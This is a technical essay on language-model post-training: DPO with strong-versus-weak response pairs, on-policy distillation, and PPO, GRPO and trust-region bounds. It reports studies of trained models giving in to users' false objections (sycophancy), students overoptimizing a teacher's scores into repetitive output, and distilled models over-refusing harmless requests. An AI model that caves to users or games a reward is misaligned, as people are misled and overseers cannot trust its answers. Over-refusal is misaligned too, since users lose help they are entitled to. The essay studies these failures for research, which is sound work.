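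The recipe comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched the average score of Tülu 3, whose developers had used much stronger models and GPT-4o as a judge. A smaller experiment shows how a model can surpass both of its teachers. Llama-3.2-3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised training on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Using DPO to train it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading.

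A short derivation accounts for this. Let p_S and p_W be the probabilities that the strong and the weak model give to a response. When each pair contains one response from each and the strong model's always wins, Bayes' rule gives the chance that y₁ is the winner as

σ( log[ p_S(y₁)/p_W(y₁) ] − log[ p_S(y₂)/p_W(y₂) ] ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward log(p_S/p_W). The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref · (p_S/p_W)^(1/β). It shifts the reference policy in the direction from the weak model to the strong one, rather than imitating the strong model, and at β = 0.1 the exponent is 10. Suppose responses differ only in whether they have some trait, which appears in 20% of the strong model's responses, 10% of the weak model's and 1% of the reference policy's. At the optimum, the trait would appear in 97% of responses. Real training stops well before that, and *Olmo 3*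 found early stopping important.

An example adapted from Song and colleagues shows how DPO can make a good response more likely even when it is absent from the preference data. Suppose three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a third of the time. If people prefer the second response to the first, DPO can fit this preference by lowering the weight on the first feature and raising the weight on the second. If each weight changes by 1, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred response is now less likely than before, and the third response, which nobody compared, is more likely. This is an improvement if the third response is the best, but the only evidence for that is the pattern in the features, and no on-policy sample has tested it.

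Other results with such pairs are mixed. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the preferred responses matters most, and that a wider contrast between preferred and rejected responses helps largely by raising that quality. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that using a stronger model to write the preferred responses hardly changed reasoning models' performance in mathematics, the subject of the training data, but steadily improved it in science and programming. The developers of Instella-MoE, a model that routes each token to a few of many subnetworks, reused Olmo 3's pairs. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO at first lowered benchmark accuracy and helped only after they switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between subnetworks.

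### What else the pairs teach

The ratio p_S/p_W reflects every difference between the two authors, including those unrelated to quality. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a harmful difference in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for ordinary chat. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then objected, for instance by claiming that a textbook disagreed. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards, and the later reinforcement learning stage didn't reverse the change.

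The DPO data for this model consisted of 125,000 strong–weak pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 had selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Blank and colleagues retrained the model on each of the first two parts separately. The strong–weak pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while the pairs selected by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Qwen3-32B is 22.5 times as likely to give in as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 models, each trained on responses from a different pair of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate, much as expected from the derivation.

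Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and users corrected a fact in only 11 of them. A language model judge found that 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's view. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it. Supervised training on the preferred responses increased the behaviour less than half as much as DPO did, while six other contrastive losses increased it at least as much as DPO.

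Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that such differences can also cancel the benefit of the pairs. If a feature such as bullet points appears in a share p_S of the strong model's responses and p_W of the weak model's, a classifier that sees nothing else can identify the preferred response with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_S − p_W|.

With shares of 80% and 40%, the figure is 70%, and more data from the same two authors won't lower it. The researchers took a preference dataset with responses from many models and rewrote all the responses using just one strong model and one weak model. The original data raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while the rewritten versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Using more authors, still without a judge, made up part of the difference for most of the models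 they tested.

The formula also suggests an advantage of on-policy data that the coverage theorems leave out. When the same policy writes both responses, the two shares are equal, so a feature can predict the label only if the judge's choices favour it. The sycophancy experiments don't test this because their judged pairs came from a pool of other models. They also cover only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of question.

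## From imitation learning theory to on-policy distillation

In imitation learning, a learner sees an expert's actions instead of rewards. Researchers in this field first argued for training a learner on its own behaviour when working on robots and driving games. Their argument is now the usual justification for on-policy distillation, in which a language model (the student) trains on its own responses while another, usually larger, model (the teacher) scores every token.

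### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to steer a car in a racing game from screen images. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records an expert driving and trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But a good driver rarely ends up at the edge of the track, so the recordings hardly show how to get back from there. A single mistake can take the learner into states it wasn't trained on, where it makes more mistakes.

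Suppose an episode has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's. There are two bounds, depending on where ε applies:

- If ε is the error rate on the expert's states, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.
- If ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, the excess is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards.

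With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the first bound is 100, which is no better than failing at every step. The actual cost depends on the task. If the first mistake is irreversible and every step from then on has a cost of 1, the expected cost is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t over the 100 steps, or about 37. Over 10 steps it is 0.53, so making the episode ten times as long multiplies the expected cost by about seventy. If the expert could undo any mistake at once, u would be 1 and the second bound over 100 steps would be 1. With u = 5, it would be 5. When mistakes are irreversible, u is close to T and the second bound is no better than the first.

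To get a low error rate on the learner's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and ask the expert what it would have done in each state that the policy reached.
3. Add these labelled states to all the earlier ones.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

They prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the policies has a total cost within uTε of the expert's, plus a constant. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and plenty of data in each round. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected, which may differ from the 1% that cloning achieved on the expert's states. If the learner can't learn what to do in the states its own mistakes lead to, ε is large and the guarantee is of little use.

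### The distillation algorithm

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, carried this idea over to text. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, the action is the next token, and the teacher is the expert. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The student writes a response y to a prompt x. (In a mixed version, some responses come from a fixed dataset.)
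2. At every position n, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the student's own text up to that point.
3. A divergence D measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the loss is the average over the L tokens of the response:

 (1/L) · Σₙ D( p_teacher(· | x, y₍<n₎), p_student(· | x, y₍<n₎) ).

4. A gradient step reduces this loss, treating the response as fixed text.

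If the student makes an arithmetic slip in its second line, the teacher's probabilities for the third line are conditioned on that slip. A solution written by the teacher would probably never contain the slip, so the student couldn't learn from that solution how to continue after making it.

Agarwal and colleagues used T5 students of 77 to 800 million parameters and a teacher of about 3 billion. On average, on-policy distillation improved the students 2.1 times as much as older distillation methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. In the summarization tests, training on student text beat training on a fixed dataset with every divergence tested. All the students had already been through supervised fine-tuning, because their text must be passable for the teacher's feedback to be useful.

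Unlike DAgger, which aggregates its data across iterations, the algorithm uses each batch of student text for one update and then discards it. Discarding old data doesn't in itself rule out the guarantee of Ross and colleagues, which covers any online learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Gradient steps on the latest batch have this property when the loss is convex. For a neural network the loss isn't convex, so keeping the old data wouldn't restore the guarantee either.

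The choice of divergence is also new. Forward KL, the sum of p_teacher · log(p_teacher/p_student) over possible tokens, penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL swaps the two models and penalizes the student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The DAgger argument only requires the two sets of probabilities to be close, and a small value of either divergence ensures this, so the theory provides no reason to prefer one. Many recent implementations estimate reverse KL with little computation by giving each token that the student generated a score of log p_teacher − log p_student.

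On-policy distillation probably departs most from imitation learning theory in its expert, the teacher model. DAgger's linear bound needs an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes, but a teacher given a student's faulty derivation may simply continue it. For this reason, Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, treat the teacher's reliability on student text as an open question. The student may also be too small to reproduce the teacher's behavior.

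### Does error accumulation explain the gains?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the squared term is not inherent in learning from recorded demonstrations. The paper analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss used in supervised fine-tuning, and assumes that the same network acts at every step and that some setting of its parameters reproduces the expert exactly. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall after n demonstrations is then at most of order R · log|Π|/n, where R is the range of the total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. Episode length doesn't appear in this bound. If a whole response earns one reward between 0 and 1, then R = 1 whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. The bound is weaker for an expert that chooses at random, as a language model does, but it still doesn't depend on length when R is fixed.

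This is because the logarithmic loss adds up over the whole demonstration, so a low total limits the chance of departing from the expert anywhere in the episode. A learner with a 1% error rate at each step departs somewhere in 63% of 100-step episodes. By this measure it fits the demonstrations poorly, which more demonstrations would correct. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, consulting the expert online can't do better in the worst case.

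Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested the prediction on a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, using language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They created each teacher by training the student's own base model with reinforcement learning, so that the student could represent the teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's responses matched the teacher on every task, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. If accumulating errors were the main problem with copying, supervised fine-tuning should have fallen short on the long mathematical derivations.

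Zhang and colleagues conclude that on-policy training helps when the student can't represent the teacher. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 attempts at a problem, the teacher uses a shortcut the student can't learn, and in the remaining one it uses a longer route the student can learn. They prove that, in the worst case, any method limited to recordings of the teacher needs 1,000 times as many of them, in proportion to how rare the usable solution is. A student trained on its own text can write the longer solution and find out what probability the teacher gives it. The proof treats the whole response as a single action, so no error can accumulate.

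This explanation also assumes that the teacher's probabilities roughly track correctness among responses the student can produce. That isn't always true, even of a strong teacher. One 7-billion-parameter teacher raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score on AIME problems from 25.0% to 32.8%, while another of the same size raised it only to 27.1%.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of representability from that of similarity, though. The student can represent a teacher trained from the same base model, but such a teacher also writes much like the student. For teachers that the student couldn't represent, the main comparison includes only supervised fine-tuning, which fell well short. The claim that on-policy distillation does better with such teachers rests on other studies.

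### Fixed student text

An October 2026 paper from NVIDIA, *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, is harder to reconcile with the DAgger argument. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the student generate one response to each of about 14,000 mathematics prompts before training, and then trained it on those responses throughout. This method, which they call Semi-OPD, uses the same loss and the same prompts at each step as on-policy distillation, but the responses soon stop being on-policy. They compared the methods on 17 student-teacher pairs, with models from 1.5 to 235 billion parameters.

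The fixed text did better in 14 of the 17 pairs. The table shows three of them, with average accuracy on four mathematics competitions. Overlap is the share of the 64 most likely next tokens that the two models have in common before training.

| Student and teacher | Overlap | Untrained student | On-policy | Fixed student text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 62.5% | 9.0% | 26.2% | 39.8% | 47.5% |
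| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 62.5% | 18.3% | 44.9% | 57.4% | 62.1% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2, its mathematics expert | 89.3% | 67.1% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

The first two rows somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the on-policy runs allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and long responses hurt on-policy training when overlap is low. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens for both methods, it led by 9.5 and 4.2 points at the end of training. Four of the 14 wins were also by less than a point on average over the run. Still, the advantage of fixed text fairly clearly tended to be larger for pairs with lower overlap (a correlation of −0.73).

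Zhao and colleagues also replaced the student's initial responses with the teacher's, leaving everything else unchanged, and got worse results. So the text needs to come from the student, but apparently not from the student in its current state. They argue that a student in training writes longer and stranger responses, unlike anything the teacher would write, so the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide. In terms of the older theory, the expert can no longer recover from the learner's mistakes. When the student was a base model without instruction training, however, its initial responses were too poor to learn from, and on-policy distillation did better.

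Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measured how much a teacher's token-level corrections help by inserting them as the student wrote, without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher disagreed about the most likely next token at 14% of positions. On its own, the student solved 28.4% of problems. Replacing its token with the teacher's at about 23 randomly chosen disagreements per response raised this to 36.1%, and doing so at about 408 raised it to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. Replacing one token in a failed response raised the success rate only from 9.9% to 11.3%. The teacher's advantage is evidently spread over many tokens, which favours feedback on every token over a single judgement of the whole response. But some corrections help more than others, since choosing the 23 or so positions where the two models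 differed most, instead of random ones, added another 15 to 18 percentage points.

A student that receives a teacher's corrections may not learn from them. When Li and colleagues trained students by on-policy distillation, the students' agreement with the teacher rose steadily, but their accuracy sometimes stalled or fell.

These results make error accumulation an unlikely explanation for most of the gains in mathematics. It predicts that copying should fail even when the student can represent the teacher, and that fresh student text should beat stale text, but neither prediction held up well. Dense feedback probably helps, but it can't explain all of the gains, since Zhao and colleagues used the same token-level feedback on teacher-written text with worse results. The explanation with the most direct support is closeness to the student's own distribution. The text must contain solutions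 that the student can produce, but it must also stay close enough to the teacher's own writing for the scores to be meaningful.

The older theory may still matter for agents, which run code or use tools and then have to deal with the results. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the student attempts a task, the teacher corrects its earliest error, and the student continues from there. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way came close to its 72-billion-parameter teacher on 12 benchmarks. The full method also uses reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from stopping errors early.

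### The teacher as a reward model

On a given piece of text, minimizing reverse KL means maximizing the average of log p_teacher plus a bonus for varied output. The teacher's log-probability therefore works as a reward, and a student can overoptimize it just as a policy can overoptimize a reward model.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares a run that succeeded with one that collapsed. In the successful run, a 1.5-billion-parameter student's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%. Yet the trained student solved no problem that the original couldn't solve within 1,024 attempts, and the same was true with a second teacher. Training had made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Both teachers came from reinforcement learning on the student's own starting model, so they probably had little to teach that was entirely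 new.

In the other run, Qwen3-4B taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, but by the end 99.4% of the student's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The figures for the teacher's own responses were 2.1% and zero. Even before training began, however, the teacher gave high scores to overlong, repetitive student responses, because once a passage has repeated itself a few times, another repetition is the most likely continuation. Excluding responses that reached the length limit from the teacher's scoring reduced the damage and raised average accuracy by about 3 points.

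In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested which of a teacher's mistakes a student picks up. They trained teachers to end an eight-item list one item early about 20% of the time, a mistake the students had made at most once in 808 samples. Using models from four families, they then distilled the teachers into the students for 42 steps on student-written text, with either forward or reverse KL. Forward KL raised the students' rate of this error by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points.

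A short calculation shows why. Let p be the student's probability of making the mistake and q the teacher's. For a choice between two options, the log-odds of the mistake move at a rate proportional to

- q − p under forward KL,
- p(1 − p) · [ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ] under reverse KL.

When the teacher makes the mistake with probability q = 0.2 and the student with probability p = 0.0007, the forward-KL gradient is about 0.2 and the reverse-KL gradient about 0.004, roughly fifty times smaller. Both are zero only when p = q, so reverse KL delays the mistake but doesn't rule it out. Over 210 steps, three of eight runs with one model learned it. Students that already made the mistake in as few as 0.11% of samples learned it within the original 42 steps. Li and colleagues confirmed the role of the small factor in the reverse-KL gradient by enlarging that gradient at that one decision,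 after which the student learned the mistake.

The same factor slows down useful lessons. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, taught a student to use programming interfaces released after it was. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student soon named the right interface as often as the teacher did. With reverse KL alone, it learned much more slowly, even though the loss covered the whole vocabulary at each position. A developer who uses reverse KL to keep a student from picking up a teacher's rare faults therefore also delays its learning of anything it has never done before.

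### Evidence on safety behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning ability, mostly in mathematics, and it may not carry over to refusals or honesty. The few results on safety suggest that the details of the loss matter there too.

Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign, with a teacher that refused 17.5% of the benign ones. The token-level losses moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. A loss on the whole response, which also accounts for how each token affects later disagreement between the two models, did clearly worse and made the student refuse nearly all the benign requests. This loss rewards openings that lead to agreement. Refusals are short and formulaic, so once one has begun, the models agree about the rest, while helpful answers leave much more room to differ.

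The recovery problem also appears in safety training. In *EOPSA* (2026), the teacher is the student's own base model with added instructions to refuse harmful requests. Its guidance breaks down late in responses where the student has already started to comply, and the instructions also cause style changes unrelated to safety. However, a teacher's flaws don't always transfer to the student. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student trained on its own text with that teacher did not start over-refusing.

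*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the most direct comparison of student and teacher text for safety. The teacher's pretraining included safety material throughout, which makes its refusals harder to undo. After distillation on student text, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on grade-school mathematics, a harmless task that often erodes safety training. The success rate of harmful requests rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 points for a student with only ordinary safety training. Student text transferred this robustness better than teacher text did, but the experiments used reverse KL on the student's text and forward KL on the teacher's. The direction of the KL mattered a lot for list errors, so it may explain part of the difference here too.

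## From policy improvement bounds to PPO, GRPO and mirror descent

Generating responses is slow, so developers like to take several training steps on each batch. But after the first step, the batch no longer comes from the policy being updated. A 2002 theorem bounds how far a policy can safely move before it needs new data. PPO and GRPO, the standard algorithms for reinforcement learning on language models, descend from that theorem.

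### The improvement bound

The advantage of an action is how much more reward it leads to, on average, than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. A learner can estimate advantages from its own experience and then switch to the actions with the highest estimates. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this greedy switch can make the policy worse, because the estimates contain errors and the new policy reaches states that the old one rarely visited.

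Their remedy is to move only part of the way. If π is the old policy and π′ the greedy one, the new policy follows π′ with probability α at each step and π otherwise. They prove that

improvement ≥ α/(1 − γ) · ( A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ).

A is the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose, over the states π visits. The discount factor γ makes a reward one step later count γ times as much, and ε is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, that π′ has in any single state. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α², so a small enough step always improves the policy if A is positive.

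The steps that guarantee improvement are tiny. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, A is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, Kakade and Langford recommend a step size of α = 0.00025. The new policy then follows the better one in one action out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From a penalty to a constraint to a clip

Mixing two policies is awkward when they are neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any pair of policies. The penalty becomes C times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state, where C = 2εγ/(1 − γ)² and ε is now the largest absolute advantage of any action. A learner that maximizes the estimated gain minus this penalty can't get worse, because keeping the old policy makes that difference zero.

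With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 19,800. A change of 0.01 nats in a single state then costs 198, although the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 when each step pays at most 1. The bound could never approve such a change. The 2015 paper therefore departs from the theorem in three ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the KL divergence, which allows larger steps but no longer weighs the size of a step against its expected gain.
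- It limits the average KL divergence over states instead of the largest, so the policy may change a great deal in a few states.
- It estimates the advantages from samples, whereas the theorem assumes exact values.

The result no longer guarantees improvement, though on simulated robots and Atari games TRPO usually did improve steadily.

TRPO also needs an expensive calculation to enforce its limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a change to the objective. Let ρ be the probability of a sampled action under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For each action, PPO maximizes

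min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where A is now the estimated advantage of that action and ε is the clip range, usually 0.2. Suppose an action has an advantage of 1 and training has already raised its ratio to 1.5. The first term is 1.5 and the second 1.2, so the objective is 1.2. Raising the ratio further leaves it at 1.2, so this action stops pushing the policy. If the advantage is −1 instead, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2, the objective is −1.5, and the gradient still pushes the ratio down. PPO thus ignores changes that go too far in the profitable direction but still corrects those that went the wrong way.

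Clipping removes the incentive to push the probability ratio past the clipping threshold, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from getting there. A ratio can still pass 1.2 in one large step, or because updates for other actions also change it. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" calls the clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but it bounds the unclipped estimate from below, not true performance. The unclipped estimate already ignores the change in the states visited, which the 2002 penalty was meant to account for.

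Clipping still did best in the paper's experiments. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74, and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the robot worse than random. The predicted failure therefore did occur in these experiments, which used small networks trained from random weights.

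### Does clipping matter in preference training?

A language model starts from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and in most contexts only a few next tokens are likely. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that large, destructive updates are therefore rare. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on summaries and on dialogue, and found that PPO's clip acted on less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. Removing it did no harm and, if anything, slightly raised the reward. (The clip is separate from the KL penalty towards the reference policy, which they kept.)

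They also questioned PPO's value network, a second model that predicts reward partway through a response to make the advantage estimates less noisy. Reward was lower when the estimates relied more on this network. They recommend two older, simpler alternatives. REINFORCE raises or lowers the log-probability of a whole response in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, and RLOO uses the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt as the baseline. The table gives win rates against the responses in the datasets, as judged by GPT-4.

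| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The PPO row in particular needs some caution. Its Llama dialogue model averaged 16.5 tokens per response, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO baseline was badly tuned. The test that removes the clip from PPO is more convincing because it changes little else. The study shows that the simpler methods raise the score well, but it doesn't show that they are safer to run for longer, because it did not examine overoptimization.

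These results are more consistent with the theory than they appear. If the data come from a policy almost identical to the current one, the penalty in the bound is close to zero and clipping has no effect. And if a whole response counts as one action, as in REINFORCE, there are no later states for the policy to drift into. Reweighting old responses by their probability ratio then gives an estimate that is correct on average. But the ratio is a product over tokens, so it can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the response is about 21,000, and a few such responses would dominate the batch.

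### What GRPO keeps and drops

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which drops PPO's value network and keeps its clip. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The GRPO loss in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also includes a KL penalty for diverging from the reference policy. Lambert notes that many adaptations for reasoning have since turned that penalty off.

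If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, its advantages would be RLOO's multiplied by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight). Because of the division, they are not in units of reward, so comparing them with the penalty in the improvement bound makes little sense. The division also makes an equal gain in success rate count about five times as much on a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time as on one that it solves half the time.

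### Two copies of the same model

The low clipping rate that Ahmadian and colleagues measured depends on data that are nearly on-policy. In later training systems, the data are less so. An inference engine, software built for fast generation, writes the responses, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. The engine and the trainer round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Many systems also let the engine keep generating with old weights while the trainer computes new ones.

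For responses of up to T tokens, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive two versions of the improvement bound. With rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty is at most

- 2T(T − 1) · D², where D is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any token, and also at most
- 4 times the sum of that distance over the tokens of a response, on average.

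Total variation is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. For 1,000 tokens and a distance of 0.01 at every token, the penalties are about 200 and 40, while the reward can't improve by more than 2. If the policies instead differ by 0.1 at one token and agree at all the others, the first penalty is about 20,000 and the second is only 0.4. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds the classical bounds too loose to guarantee improvement for long responses. It restores a guarantee by deriving tighter bounds and applying the limit to whole responses.

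PPO's clip is a poor measure of total variation distance, because that distance is half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens from the sampling policy and the clip uses only one sample. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio ρ is 100, so PPO clips the update, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. In their second example, PPO does not clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, even though 0.19 of probability has moved. Their method, DPPO, instead blocks an update when the token's probability has changed by more than a set amount.

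The stability test for DPPO involved training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no limit on the update collapsed even at very low learning rates. So did a method that clipped relative to probabilities recomputed by the trainer. DPPO stayed stable when it measured changes from the probabilities given by the inference engine that generated the data, but collapsed when it used the recomputed probabilities instead. The theory predicts this, because the bound concerns the policy that produced the data.

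Qi and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the instability. They started from an unstable method and blocked only updates that had lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with negative advantage. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, yet blocking them stabilized training. Clipping can therefore matter even when it is rarely applied, so the 5% figure is weaker evidence that clipping is unnecessary. This doesn't overturn the finding that the earlier preference runs, which used fresher data, didn't need clipping.

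DPPO also raised the score of a learned reward model faster and further than GRPO in two preference-training runs. This evidence is ambiguous because overoptimization also raises that score. One of the trained models had a length-adjusted win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which suggests that at least some of the gain was real.

### Corrections for the mismatch

Engineers can address the mismatch between training and inference at its source, by using higher precision or making inference match the trainer bit for bit. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) argues that these fixes won't be possible everywhere and that the algorithm has to tolerate some mismatch.

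The usual algorithmic correction is truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, up to a cap. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the mismatch behaves like a shift in log-odds whose typical size hardly depends on how likely the token is, so they cap the shift instead of the ratio. With a cap of 1, the ratio can reach 2.7 for a token to which the engine gives a 1% probability, but only 1.07 for a token at 90%. The cap introduces some bias but keeps the error bounded.

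*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) separates the two causes, rounding differences and old weights, by having the trainer also compute each token's probability with the engine's old weights. The rounding difference stayed roughly constant during training, but the lag from old weights grew because a biased update increases the next lag, which biases the next update further.

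They compared corrections on small Qwen3 models learning an arithmetic puzzle. One engine stored its numbers in 8 bits, and another kept the initial weights throughout. The table shows the 0.6-billion-parameter model's test accuracy after 40 training steps. Its accuracy before training was 8.2%.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None needed (on-policy) | 46.5% | 46.5% |
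| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both of the last two | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Score centering subtracts the average gradient of the log-probabilities to remove a side effect of sampling from a distribution other than the policy's. On-policy, these gradients average to zero, so a constant advantage has no effect on average. When a different engine generates the samples, the gradients no longer average to zero, and the update pulls the policy towards the engine's distribution where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. Centering is enough if the error is small and constant, but not if it grows.

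PPO failed here with old weights, but it clipped relative to the trainer's weights just before each batch, which is the wrong reference point according to Qi and colleagues. Li and colleagues' method (DLC) clips relative to the engine's weights and adds score centering. It also copies the current weights to the engine when the importance weights become so uneven that the effective sample size falls below half the batch size. With old weights, DLC reached 31.7% on the smaller model, no better than the two older corrections combined. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, DLC prevented collapses that clipping alone did not, but it did so by copying the weights, which makes the data on-policy again.

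In Qi and colleagues' long runs, truncated importance sampling made training less stable than the untruncated version did. The table compares it with no correction over 40 steps. The two results are compatible, since truncated importance sampling can be better than no correction and still harm training later in a run.

### Mirror descent

The TRPO paper notes that its exact algorithm resembles mirror descent, an older optimization method in which each step balances the expected gain against the distance from the current point. For a language model, the next policy, π_{t+1}, maximizes E[r] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_t), where π_t is the latest policy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the reweighting formula behind DPO, with π_t in place of the reference policy and τ in place of β. Because the penalty is always measured from the latest policy, it limits the size of each step but not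 the total distance moved.

Developers can fit this update by regression, training log(π/π_t) towards r/τ − log Z for each sampled response, where Z is the normalizing constant. They must estimate Z, which cancels in DPO because DPO compares pairs of responses. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the policy is right 1% of the time, and τ = 0.05. Then log Z is 15.4. A group of 16 responses contains no correct answer 85% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0 for log Z. If the group contains one correct answer, the estimate is 17.2.

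The developers of Kimi K1.5 and K2 replaced log Z with the average reward divided by τ. In the example, the true value of this replacement is 0.2 and the two estimates are 0 and 1.25, so the noise is much smaller. But 0.2 is far below the true log Z of 15.4, so the regression's solution is no longer the mirror descent update.

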